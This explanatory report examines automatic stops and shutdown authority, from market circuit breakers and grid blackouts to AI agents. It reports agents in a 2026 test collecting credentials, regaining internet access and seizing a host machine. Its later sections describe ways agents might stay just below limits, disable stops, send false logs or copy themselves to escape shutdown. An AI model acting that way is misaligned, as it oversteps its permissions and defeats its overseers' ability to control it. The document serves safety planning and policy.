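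Pre-trade risk limits work at the broker. SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires a broker's systems to check orders before they reach an exchange and to block any that look mistaken or duplicated, or that would take the customer or the broker past a preset financial limit. Such a limit stops only the source of the trouble and leaves the market open. The rule was in force before Knight's loss, and Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate about compliance five months earlier. The SEC found that Knight, in its reviews, had mostly listed its existing controls and checked that they ran, and had not considered what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned.

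### How the market safeguards performed

On 24 August 2015, a sharp fall at the opening triggered 1,278 price-band pauses in 471 shares and funds, by the SEC staff's count. Most were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Traders value a fund from the prices of the shares it holds, so they could not price it with confidence while some of those shares were paused or had not yet opened. Some funds fell much further than the shares they held. The pauses were meant to give buyers time to return, but they also hid prices, which discouraged buying.

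The market-wide halt did not trigger that morning. The largest fund tracking the S&P 500 fell 7.8 per cent, while the index fell only about 5.3 per cent, partly because it still used the previous day's prices for shares that had not opened. Exchanges later changed the reference price used at the opening and the procedure for restarting trading in a paused share.

China's rule for halting its entire stock market lasted four trading days. From 4 January 2016, a 5 per cent fall in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. The index hit both thresholds on the first day, reaching the second within about six minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January, it fell 5 per cent less than 15 minutes after the market opened, then hit the 7 per cent threshold almost as soon as trading resumed. Regulators suspended the rule that night.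 *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise prices and added to volatility.

The US market-wide trading halts went better in March 2020, as fear of COVID-19 spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives their times to the second.

| Date | Index crosses 7 per cent | Fall by the close |
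|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 am | 7.6 per cent |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 am | 9.5 per cent |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 am | 12 per cent |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 pm | 5.2 per cent |

Each halt lasted 15 minutes, and the index never reached the 13 per cent threshold. The group, made up of the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator with trading firms as advisers, concluded that the halts worked as intended and appeared to calm the market. Its members were therefore judging a system they ran. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a statistical comparison and reached a similar overall conclusion, with more reservations. It found that volatility rose just after trading reopened, although buyers also returned to the worst-hit shares.

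### Whether an approaching halt speeds up selling

Investors who expect the market to close may sell while they still can, and their selling can trigger the closure. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with and without a halt and finds that volatility rises drastically as prices near the threshold, which makes the halt more likely. The paper's analysis of market data supports the model. Chen, quoted by MIT Sloan, questioned whether the market needed to pause so often during "a major fundamental shock", when prices had good reason to fall.

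Researchers at the WFE, the international industry body for exchanges, found that in March 2020 traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of the magnet effect. But three of those halts came less than six minutes after the market opened, following heavy overnight falls in futures. That left little time for an approaching halt to affect how people traded, so March 2020 is a weak test of the magnet effect.

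China's thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so investors returning from the first halt could see that the second was close. In the United States the gap is six points. Limits can also reinforce each other. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of shares that reached their own upper price limits during the market collapse. By one measure, the pull of those limits grew sixfold when the index came within 3 per cent of the market-wide threshold. The magnet effect is a real risk, but it is probably manageable where thresholds are far apart and traders expect the market to reopen.

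### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Exchanges can stop trading because most orders can wait. An electricity grid has to match supply and demand continuously, so its automatic protections disconnect some parts to save the rest. These protections activated across Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, but both countries still lost power. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, summarises a 49-member expert panel's findings and calls the event Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years.

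Voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth to sustain electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it holds the voltage down. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to the electricity they produced:

Q = kP

*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) uses a typical setting in which a plant absorbs about 0.2 megavars of reactive power for each megawatt it produces. At that ratio, when large plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts in the minute before the collapse, they stopped absorbing about 100 megavars, and the voltage rose. Each plant that then disconnected to protect itself from high voltage reduced absorption further and raised the voltage for neighbouring plants.

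The timeline below combines ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the panel, with Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages begin to rise |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 megawatts |
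| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Operators could have lowered the voltage with shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and staff had to decide to connect the rest and then switch it in by hand. They had disconnected some of it minutes earlier, when power swings across the European grid had pulled the voltage down. The standard measures against those swings, which included reconnecting lines and cutting exports, then raised the voltage. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) concludes that a response planned for one problem can aggravate another.

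Automatic load shedding did operate in Spain, and the panel found that it met its requirements. But it was triggered by falling frequency, a sign of too little generation, and the frequency fell only after high voltage had already driven many plants off the grid. Cutting off customers also reduces the load on power lines, which tends to raise the voltage. Load shedding would have relieved overloaded lines in Ohio in 2003, but in Spain it came too late and tended to worsen the high voltage.

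Some plants' protections were also too sensitive. The panel found that some were set to trip below the required voltage, and that some disconnected plants instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. Spain allowed the main grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, but plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, which left almost no margin between permitted operation and mass disconnection. At Granada, the main grid was at 417.9 kilovolts, below even the stricter European limit of 420. A plant's protection often measures the voltage on its own side of a transformer, where it can be higher than the voltage grid operators monitor.

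Even the rules for classifying the incident did not count the high voltage as a violation. A chapter of the panel's report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) explains that Spain's voltage was more than 10 per cent too high for 16 seconds. The rules count a voltage violation only after 30 seconds.

The panel recommends automatic control of reactors, plants that respond to voltage, and defence plans that cover fast voltage rises. The recommendations are voluntary, and it is too soon to know whether they work. According to UKERC, Spain's grid operator had already identified the problem with renewable plants and was waiting for regulatory approval to change the rules.

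### Rules for designing an automatic stop

The first decision is what to measure. A good measure changes before the harm is done and is taken at the point where actions leave the system. Knight's monitoring tool counted trades that had already happened, whereas a limit on the router's outgoing orders would have blocked the orders before they became trades. Spain's load shedding measured frequency when the danger was voltage. In August 2015, the index was partly out of date. The choice of measure can also affect behaviour near the limit. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows mathematically that basing a halt on volatility instead of the price level weakens the magnet effect.

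The limit has to allow for what happens between crossing it and stopping. If h is the most harm the operator can accept, r is the rate at which harm grows and t(act) is the time the stop takes to work, the limit c must satisfy

c ≤ h − r × t(act)

Suppose Knight could have accepted $100 million in unwanted positions and the router took 10 seconds to shut down. At $150 million a minute, the positions would have grown by another $25 million during the shutdown, so the limit should have been no higher than $75 million. The limit must also be above normal variation. US exchanges had a threshold too high to halt trading in the flash crash, but the MWCB Working Group considers thresholds they used in earlier years too low. The group cited the experience with those thresholds when it declined to support cutting the 7 per cent trigger to 5 per cent.

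A pause should be long enough for whatever has to happen before activity resumes. Five seconds was enough for computers to send new buy orders, but 15 minutes did not change Chinese investors' minds. If people have to find a fault, nobody can know in advance how long that will take, so the system should stay off until someone approves a restart. Markets reopen on a timer because closing them does serious harm, but a single trading program or AI agent can usually stay off longer.

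Linked systems need compatible limits, which may mean that they stop together and restart in a planned order. In March 2020, S&P 500 futures hit a 5 per cent overnight limit before three of the month's four halts in share trading, which required a 7 per cent fall. Futures traders therefore lost the use of their market when others wanted its prices. That October, the futures exchange moved its limit to 7 per cent. It also arranged for futures to reopen 10 minutes into a share halt, so that traders can see a futures price before shares resume.

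The last rule, for failures that nobody planned for, is that designers should check what each stop would set off next. A stop that only removes the ability to act, such as a trading halt, is fairly safe whatever the cause of the failure, but one that intervenes, such as load shedding, can do harm if the diagnosis built into it is wrong. Albustami and Taha built a check for voltage protection that predicts whether one disconnection will cause others. In their simulations it flagged every event that led to a second disconnection, but nobody has yet reported using it to run a real grid.

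### A cap on new credentials

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 AI agents in one evaluation and wants to stop them if they start collecting credentials (passwords and access tokens), as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. In normal work, the agents together use about 20 credentials an hour for the first time. All the figures in this example are invented.

The systems that accept the credentials should do the counting, because agents may be able to alter their own records. They should also count across all the agents, because with a limit of three each, 1,000 agents could collect 3,000 credentials. Rule 15c3-5 requires limits for a broker as a whole for much the same reason.

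The developer sets the limit at 50 credentials in any 60 minutes. If the agents' normal needs arise independently, the count would rise from 20 to 50 by chance less than once in a century. Real tasks come in batches, so the developer should test the limit on past runs before relying on it. If the agents start taking 10 extra credentials a minute, they will cross the limit after three minutes. If the stop takes another 30 seconds, they will have taken 35 extra credentials. At the same rate, they would have taken about 3,340 in the 5 hours 34 minutes between OpenAI's alert and its first stop on 19 July.

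When the count reaches 50, the login systems reject all unfamiliar credentials and the developer's software suspends every agent in the evaluation. Suspending only the busiest agent would leave the others free to use what it had shared. The agents stay suspended until a named person approves a restart, and staff revoke the stolen credentials in the meantime. If the counter stops reporting, the software responds as if the limit had been breached, which avoids the mistake made with FirstEnergy's alarms.

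This cap would miss an agent that used a stolen password on another company's website, because the login would not go through the developer's systems. A limit on outbound connections applies to this case too. If a test is supposed to have no internet access, the limit should be zero, so the developer doesn't need to estimate normal use.

### Automatic stops that AI developers have described

Operator, an agent that OpenAI released in January 2025 to carry out tasks in a web browser, had one of the simpler automatic stops. On some sensitive sites, such as email, it paused if the user became inactive or left the page. This rule depends only on whether a person is watching, so it requires no judgment about what the agent is doing, but it cannot protect an evaluation that runs unattended overnight.

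After the intrusions of 2026, developers turned their attention to unattended agents. Anthropic's classifier for hacking tests stops the task without waiting for a person. OpenAI plans to stop agents when staff do not answer a page, whereas previously the agents would continue. This stop would be slower than Anthropic's because it still waits for someone to respond. Anthropic's follows the design rules more closely because it acts before the action leaves the system and does not restart the task on a timer.

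Neither company has published how often its stops trip by mistake or how long they take to take effect. Anthropic tested its live monitors on past intrusions, which covered only failures it already knew about. Knight had also tested that its controls worked as intended, but had not checked which failures they didn't cover.

### Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

Suspending an agent can itself cause damage. An agent suspended while moving customer records may have deleted the old copies before writing the new ones. One suspended while paying suppliers may have sent half the payments without recording which. Knight's staff had a similar problem when they spread the fault by trying to return a running system to an earlier state.

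Databases avoid half-finished changes by grouping them into transactions, which either take effect completely or not at all. An agent's tools can work the same way, so that a stop takes effect between steps and the agent leaves a record of what it has finished. Developers can then build a stop with three grades. The first blocks new actions that reach outside the system, the second gives the current step a few seconds to finish, and the third cuts everything off. If an agent is attacking another company, the stop should go straight to the third grade, because the agent's current step may be the harmful one.

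Some agents do work that cannot wait, such as balancing a network or watching a patient's readings. Before relying on a stop for these agents, the operator has to prepare a replacement, either a simpler program or a person on duty. Interrupting an agent is much less disruptive if its steps can be undone. False alarms then do less harm, so the operator can set a lower limit for triggering the stop.

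### Agents that know the limit

An AI agent can react to a limit, as investors can, whereas Knight's router could not. An agent that learns of the cap on credentials could hurry to finish before the stop triggers, as sellers may do before a trading halt. It could also stay just below the cap. At 49 new credentials an hour, 29 more than normal, a group of agents could collect nearly 700 extra in a day without triggering the stop.

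A second, daily limit removes most of that room. Normal use in the example is 480 credentials a day, and a limit of 600 would also trip by chance less than once in a century. The agents could then take at most about 120 extra a day. The developer could also vary the limits at random and keep them out of anything the agents can read, although agents might still discover them by trial and error. But an honest agent that doesn't know about a limit can't ask for permission before reaching it.

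The behaviour of OpenAI's agents in July makes it reasonable to expect that some agents will look for ways around a stop. The stop should therefore run in systems that the agents cannot change, such as the login service or the network connection. If agents do gain control of those systems, they can switch it off. On 19 July OpenAI's agents took over a machine that their test environment ran on less than four hours after the alert, so a stop running on that machine would have been reliable only if it had acted before then.

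## Who can order a shutdown and whether it can be carried out

If an agent disables its automatic stop, people need both the authority to shut it down themselves and a working switch. Electricity grid operators have long had both. They may cut off customers without permission from the customers, a court or the government, and in Texas in February 2021 they had only minutes to do it.

### The grid operator's authority

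The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the US grid, and the federal energy regulator, FERC, approves them and can fine companies that break them. TOP-001 makes each transmission operator responsible for keeping its area reliable, by acting itself or instructing others. A company that receives an instruction must obey unless it physically cannot or doing so would break a safety, equipment, regulatory or legal requirement. EOP-011 requires operators to plan how their staff will manually cut power to some customers (load shedding), and to be able to do it quickly enough to help.

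Staff also need protection when they use this authority. An operator who expects to be sued or fired over an unnecessary blackout will wait for more evidence. After FirstEnergy's operators failed to shed load (cut power to some customers) in 2003, the official task force recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation when they shed load under approved guidelines. The Texas Supreme Court went further in 2023, holding that ERCOT, the organization that runs the main Texas grid, has sovereign immunity, so people harmed in the 2021 emergency generally cannot recover damages from it.

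### Texas, 15 February 2021

During an Arctic storm in Texas, demand for heating was very high, while frozen equipment and gas shortages were shutting down power plants. A grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz in the United States, falls when customers use more power than the plants supply. At about 1:20 am ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, declared its highest emergency level and ordered utilities to cut 1,000 megawatts of demand. More plants failed, and at about 1:51 am the frequency dropped below 59.4 hertz.

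Generators could disconnect to avoid damage after nine minutes below 59.4 hertz, and losing many of them at once would probably have brought down the whole grid. ERCOT's operators ordered further power cuts, bringing the total to 10,500 megawatts, and the frequency rose back above 59.4 hertz after 4 minutes 23 seconds, with 4 minutes 37 seconds left. The frequency stopped falling just above 59.3 hertz, where automatic load shedding would have started, so the recovery depended on people ordering the cuts and other people carrying them out.

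The cuts lasted nearly three days and reached 20,000 megawatts at their peak. A joint investigation by FERC and NERC found that more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for up to four days. Utilities had planned to rotate the outages so that nobody would be without power for long. But they had to cut so much, while sparing circuits that served hospitals and other essential users, that many had few circuits left to rotate. The state's health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm, about two-thirds of them from hypothermia. Some of these people would have died even without the power cuts, and a collapse of the whole grid could have lasted for weeks.

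Some of the cuts also made the shortage worse. Utilities disconnected facilities that supplied gas to power plants because the owners had not registered them as critical. Freezing reduced the gas supply more, but this mistake was avoidable. NERC later changed its emergency standard to require that load-shedding plans account for such facilities. Anyone planning to switch off an AI system likewise needs to list beforehand who depends on it.

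### The layers at which an AI system can be stopped

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes shutdown mechanisms for AI systems at many levels, from chips and buildings to software and networks. An AI system therefore has no single equivalent of ERCOT's control room. Each level has an "intervention owner", the organisation with technical control of the switch, which may not be the developer. Most levels allow both narrow and broad actions. For example, a network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

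The table applies this approach to six layers. The speeds are rough estimates for the technical step alone, once someone has decided to take it.

| Layer | Who controls it | How fast it works | What else it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent session | The developer or customer running the agent | Seconds | The agent's unfinished work |
| Model access | The developer, or a cloud company that offers the model | Minutes to hours | Every other customer's use of the model |
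| Weights | The developer and anyone else with a copy | Hours to days, because staff must find every copy | Research and services built on the model |
| Cloud account | The cloud provider | Minutes | Everything else the customer runs there |
| Data centre | The building's operator | Minutes to hours | Other customers in the building |
| Electricity | The utility or grid operator | Minutes to cut the supply, but hours or days until backup power runs out | The whole site, and perhaps its neighbours |

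The narrowest shutdown that works is usually the best, but an agent can evade a narrow shutdown by spreading. Ending a session does not stop a copy running elsewhere, and withdrawing a model from customers does not prevent someone who holds its weights from running it. Finding every copy can be slow even inside one company, as it was for OpenAI in July 2026.

Feldgoise and colleagues distinguish two cases. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer can cut off that person's access. If an agent has escaped without its operator knowing, responders may need several broader stops at once, which takes more coordination and disrupts more people. Feldgoise and colleagues list the questions that an order has to answer:

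- Where is the incident coming from?
- What is the least disruptive measure, or combination of measures, that will end it?
- Who owns the switch, and how can officials reach them?
- How will anyone check that it worked?

Suppose an agent is attacking hospitals from machines that a small company rents in a shared data centre. The least disruptive measure may be to disconnect those machines from the network. The data centre's operator can do that if officials can reach its duty manager at night. The hospitals can then check whether the attacks have stopped. Each step depends on the one before it, so if officials are wrong about where the agent is running, the operator will disconnect the wrong machines even if they do everything else correctly.

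Developers are working mainly on the layers they control. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These could remove most of the delay in ending an agent's session, but they would not stop an agent that had moved to another company's computers.

### Why cutting the power may not work

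*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University study (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), lists six steps for stopping an AI system: monitoring, revoking credentials or disconnecting the network voluntarily, shutting down the model, shutting down the data centre, forcing network companies to disconnect it, and finally cutting the electricity. Agents have already weakened the first two steps. During tests, some have shown signs of being able to avoid monitoring, and some have used credentials their operators did not know about.

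The study's scenario involves a moderately dangerous agent running on hardware that officials can identify. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a shared data centre. The licence gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or the machines it runs on. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials under the firm's own billing account, extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and sends the firm false logs that show nothing wrong.

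Colgan and colleagues chose this middle case because they think officials might ignore the legal obstacles if civilisation were at stake. In their case the law still matters, and the earlier steps have failed. Those steps can fail because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, the agent has compromised the developer's systems, or nobody can agree quickly enough that control has been lost. A capable agent could try to cause all of these by deceiving or coercing the people involved. The failures would then tend to occur together, so a planner who multiplied their separate probabilities would badly underestimate the risk.

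The study identifies five ways an order to cut the power could fail. They include difficulty finding the agent, backup power at the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Finding the agent is hard partly because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the places that could run a dangerous agent are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it.

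The evidence on backup power is stronger because it comes from real events. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent cases of data centres that kept running after losing their grid connection. The switch to backup power can happen without anyone ordering it. In July 2024, a power line fault in Northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres, using roughly 1,500 megawatts, to move to their own backup supplies, according to NERC. The US government has also relied on this ability. In July 2026, the Energy Department told East Coast data centres to use their backup generators during a heatwave (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

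Cutting the grid supply may therefore leave the machines running until the backup generators run out of fuel. If a site holds 48 hours of fuel and the harm doubles every six hours, the harm grows 256-fold before the machines stop, unless somebody also shuts off the generators. Shutting them off requires access to the building, and anyone with that access could switch off the machines directly.

The study concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an AI system's power quickly. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that the law doesn't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site because its computers are harming people thousands of miles away. ERCOT could black out millions in minutes because the grid was in danger, but an attack on hospitals would not give a grid operator the same justification for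 disconnecting one data centre.

Some of the equipment needed for a shutdown is on its way, so part of what is missing is the legal authority to use it in an AI emergency. Texas Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, requires new electricity users of 75 megawatts or more, which include large data centres, to be ready for disconnection when the grid is shedding load. Extending such a law to AI emergencies would be easier than building switches from scratch. However, it would not cover smaller sites that could run an agent, and it would not shut off data centres' backup generators.

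If the companies involved refuse to act, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic option is to go to court. US federal judges can grant a temporary restraining order quickly, sometimes without hearing the other side, if the applicant shows immediate and irreparable harm. But an order generally binds only the parties, their agents and people acting with them, and only once they have notice of it. Officials would first have to identify the companies, and if they miss one, an AI agent with several routes to the internet may stay connected through it. Heatmap News adds that the process could take long enough for the AI agent to copy itself elsewhere.

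The study covers only US law and agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves on other computers. According to the study, some agents seem able to move to almost any device, and cutting the power is unlikely to stop them. These agents fall outside its scenario but strengthen its case against relying on cutting the power.

### The law and the proposals in December 2026

California's SB 53 does not give the state an emergency power to shut down a model. According to a 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly, the version of the bill then under discussion required developers only to disclose whether they could shut down a model. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required them to have that ability.

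Federal officials can sometimes stop a model by using powers meant for something else. In June 2026, they issued an export-control order requiring Anthropic to limit foreign access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by disabling both for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*). The government may also have other arrangements with developers. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted that the administration had not published its framework for AI models and that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

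The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, is the bill in Congress that deals most directly with shutdown. The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If an operator offers such a system to others, the bill applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules requiring companies to keep the ability to stop their systems. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

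In September, Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) asked for recommendations on several measures, including a kill switch whose effectiveness an independent organisation would keep checking. The results came on 18 November, when *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced that the state should have authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and that companies should develop verified procedures for carrying one out.

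| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model takes a risky action its developer did not intend | A system goes wrong and its company refuses to contain it |
| Who decides | Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials | State officials |
| What they can order | A slowdown or shutdown | An immediate shutdown |
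| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 48 hours for critical incidents |
| Preparation by companies | Keep the ability to stop the system | Demonstrate that ability and have it verified |

*AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) is the source for the federal trigger, and *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026) is the source for the California trigger and deadline. Neither proposal is law. H.R. 9917 is still in committee, although Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. California's legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority".

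Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, but the bill might not have applied to that breach. Broadband Breakfast notes that it covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during red-teaming (deliberate attacks to find weaknesses) or other structured testing. OpenAI's agents were in a test, and most of the activity came from an unreleased model. Testers provoke dangerous behaviour on purpose, so exempting tests makes sense while they stay inside their boundaries, but the exemption should end when an agent crosses the boundary.

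A shutdown power is also of little use to an agency that does not know about the incident. If California's 48-hour reporting deadline had applied when OpenAI opened its security incident on 5 July, the report would have been due by 19:50 UTC on 7 July, about four hours before the agents regained internet access. The federal bill's 15-day deadline, the same as SB 53's, would have been far too long.

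Under either proposal, courts would review an order after it was issued, unless legislators provided otherwise. A company can generally challenge a federal agency's order in court, and a judge can suspend the order during the case. California would have to settle the details in a bill. Reviewing an order afterwards suits a fast emergency better than requiring a court's permission first, but the review has to come within days because a mistaken order could do lasting damage to a company or its customers.

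Colgan and colleagues object that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. California's recommendations, published three weeks later, partly address this by requiring companies to demonstrate a shutdown. But in the Brown scenario, the developer could pass every demonstration and still have no control over the agent. The mid-sized firm that does have control might fall below the federal bill's revenue threshold, and its monitoring shows nothing wrong. A proposal that covered implementation would also require cloud providers and data centres to, for example, keep an emergency contact on duty and practise isolating one customer.

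Other bills are less direct. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, would have NIST develop standards for controlling agents, and Tom Kean Jr, a Republican, introduced an AI Emergency Button Act nine days later (McEachran, 2026, *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*). The FRONTIER Act could limit what California does. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas including incident reporting. According to a November summary from one of its sponsors, the bill would instead preserve more protective state laws, but the sponsors have not published a revised text.

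### Who should decide

The developer can usually act first and knows the system best. But if it stops the system, it loses revenue, research time and perhaps customers, while much of the harm from carrying on falls on other people, as it did after OpenAI let its agents continue on 27 June. The rule for raising an alarm also applies to stopping a system. Stopping is worthwhile when q > F / (F + M), where q is the probability of real danger, F is the loss from a mistaken shutdown and M is the extra harm from a late one. If F is 50 and M is 100, stopping is worthwhile for society once q exceeds 33 per cent. If the developer bears 40 of the loss but only 10 of the harm, it does better by waiting until q exceeds 80 per cent.

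These figures are invented, but they illustrate how honest and well-informed people can stop too late. Making the developer liable for more of the harm could help. If it had to pay for 60 of the 100 units of late harm, its threshold would fall to 40 per cent, close to society's. But liability would not be enough on its own, since a company may be unable to pay for a very large disaster and its on-call staff may not think about lawsuits.

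People with formal authority may also be unable to use it. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* makes this argument from the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. The board had a clear legal right to dismiss him but could not make the decision last, because the company depended on people who opposed it. In an emergency, staff may instead want the system stopped, but many more people would depend on a popular AI system, and they could oppose a shutdown.

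A government agency has no revenue to lose and must answer to legislators and courts. It can also see incidents across several companies and protect people who are not the developer's customers. But it usually learns of an incident from the company it may have to overrule. Officials could also use a shutdown power to punish a company they dislike. Published criteria and quick court review make such abuse harder. The risk of abuse is therefore a good reason to publish the federal framework.

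Under a preset rule, the person on duty acts when the system crosses a limit that regulators and companies have already agreed on, without having to persuade anyone during the emergency. In Texas this arrangement worked within minutes, although the power cuts did terrible harm that the operators could foresee. No official had to weigh the lives at risk in the cold against those at risk in a total collapse, because the rules already made protecting the grid the priority.

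The comparison is imperfect because every control room on the Texas grid could measure the same frequency, and engineers knew roughly what would happen below 59.4 hertz. Nobody has a comparable measure of how far an AI system is out of control. A preset rule can still cover specific events that are easy to check, such as an agent reaching the internet from a sealed test or creating its own administrator account, but not an ambiguous pattern spread across several companies.

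What is shut down matters as much as who decides. Suppose M is still 100, and a mistaken stop does harm of 1 if it ends an agent's session, 50 if it withdraws a whole model and 200 if it shuts down a data centre that also serves hospitals. The thresholds for ordering a stop are then about 1, 33 and 67 per cent. On-call staff should therefore be able to end a session on slight suspicion, under a preset rule and with the same protection from retaliation as grid operators. Withdrawing a model requires more evidence and a senior person who can be reached at any hour. The government's power is most useful when a company refuses to act or when the stop has to cover several companies.

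### The harm of a mistaken shutdown

Anthropic's case in June shows that a shutdown can affect more users than the people ordering it require. The government wanted to limit foreign access to two models, and every customer lost them. The case is weak evidence of how disruptive it would be to lose an established system, because Anthropic had released Fable 5 for general use only on 9 June. A model in use for a year would be part of many more companies' daily work.

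McEachran warns that a shutdown could disrupt operations around the world and that organisations need a plan for one. A translation service can go a day without its model, but a hospital that uses one to sort urgent messages may need a replacement within minutes. The staff who used to do the work may also have forgotten how, or the organisation may have cut their jobs. The first hours of a shutdown are therefore likely to be the most dangerous for users, and a short, mistaken shutdown can do much of the damage of a long one.

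The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) predicts that a compulsory switch would itself bring about the disaster. This could happen if, for example, an attacker imitated a government order and disabled a service that millions of people use. That risk is a strong reason to design the switch carefully, such as by requiring two people to authorise a broad stop and spreading the switches among several companies. Developers and cloud providers can already turn off their services, and attackers can already target those controls, so the risk is a weaker reason to have no switch.

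Developers can also reduce the disruption from a shutdown by moving essential users to an older model that is not involved in the incident, or by slowing the system down before stopping it. H.R. 9917 allows a slowdown as well as a shutdown, so officials would have a less disruptive option. However, a slowdown is a poor choice against an agent that is stealing credentials, because the agent can do serious damage with very few actions.

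### The decision to restart

The power to restart an agent should be separate from the power to stop it. Whoever stops an agent has to act on suspicion, while whoever restarts it usually has time to find out whether the suspicion was right, but is also under pressure from everyone whose work is waiting. Power grids separate the two decisions. In an ERCOT emergency, utilities that have cut off customers wait for ERCOT's permission before reconnecting them, and in February 2021 ERCOT restored power in steps as generation returned.

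Let q now be the probability that the danger remains, H the harm if it does and C the cost of staying off for another day. If another day's investigation would settle the matter, it is better to wait as long as

q × H > C

Suppose H is 100. If delaying an evaluation causes a loss of 1 a day, the developer should wait until q is below 1 per cent. If suspending a service causes a loss of 20 a day, restarting is reasonable once q is below 20 per cent. An internal test should therefore meet a much stricter standard before restarting than a service that hospitals depend on. Companies may be tempted to hold internal tests to the looser standard, because nobody outside the company will notice them restarting.

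Before approving a restart, the person responsible should have evidence that:

- staff know what the agents were trying to do, and have checked this against records that the agents could not alter
- they have closed the route the agents used and tested likely alternatives
- they have revoked every credential the agents may hold, including any the agents created
- they have searched for copies and messages left on other systems
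- the monitor and the automatic stop work when someone deliberately triggers them

When OpenAI resumed its evaluations on 7 July, it had closed one route and revoked credentials, but it had not established what the agents were trying to do.

The person who approves the restart should not be responsible for the stopped project's deadline. For a serious incident, someone outside the company should also review the evidence, since staff who missed the problem once may miss it again. This need not be slow if the reviewer already knows the systems.

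Restarting a few agents at a time limits the damage if the problem returns, but it is a weak test of whether the problem has gone. If each agent independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misbehaving on a given day, a one-day trial with 10 agents has only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the problem, compared with 63 per cent for a full run of 1,000 agents. A small trial reveals even less if the misbehaviour depends on many agents exchanging messages, as it did in July. Staff therefore need to recreate the conditions of the incident in a sealed environment, where the route the agents used before appears to be open, and see whether they use it again.

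## Communicating when shared systems fail

A decision to stop or restart a system takes effect only when it reaches the people who will carry it out. On 27 June 2017, the Danish shipping company Maersk lost its email, office telephones and address lists just when its staff most needed instructions. The cause was NotPetya, destructive malware disguised as ransomware.

### How NotPetya reached Maersk

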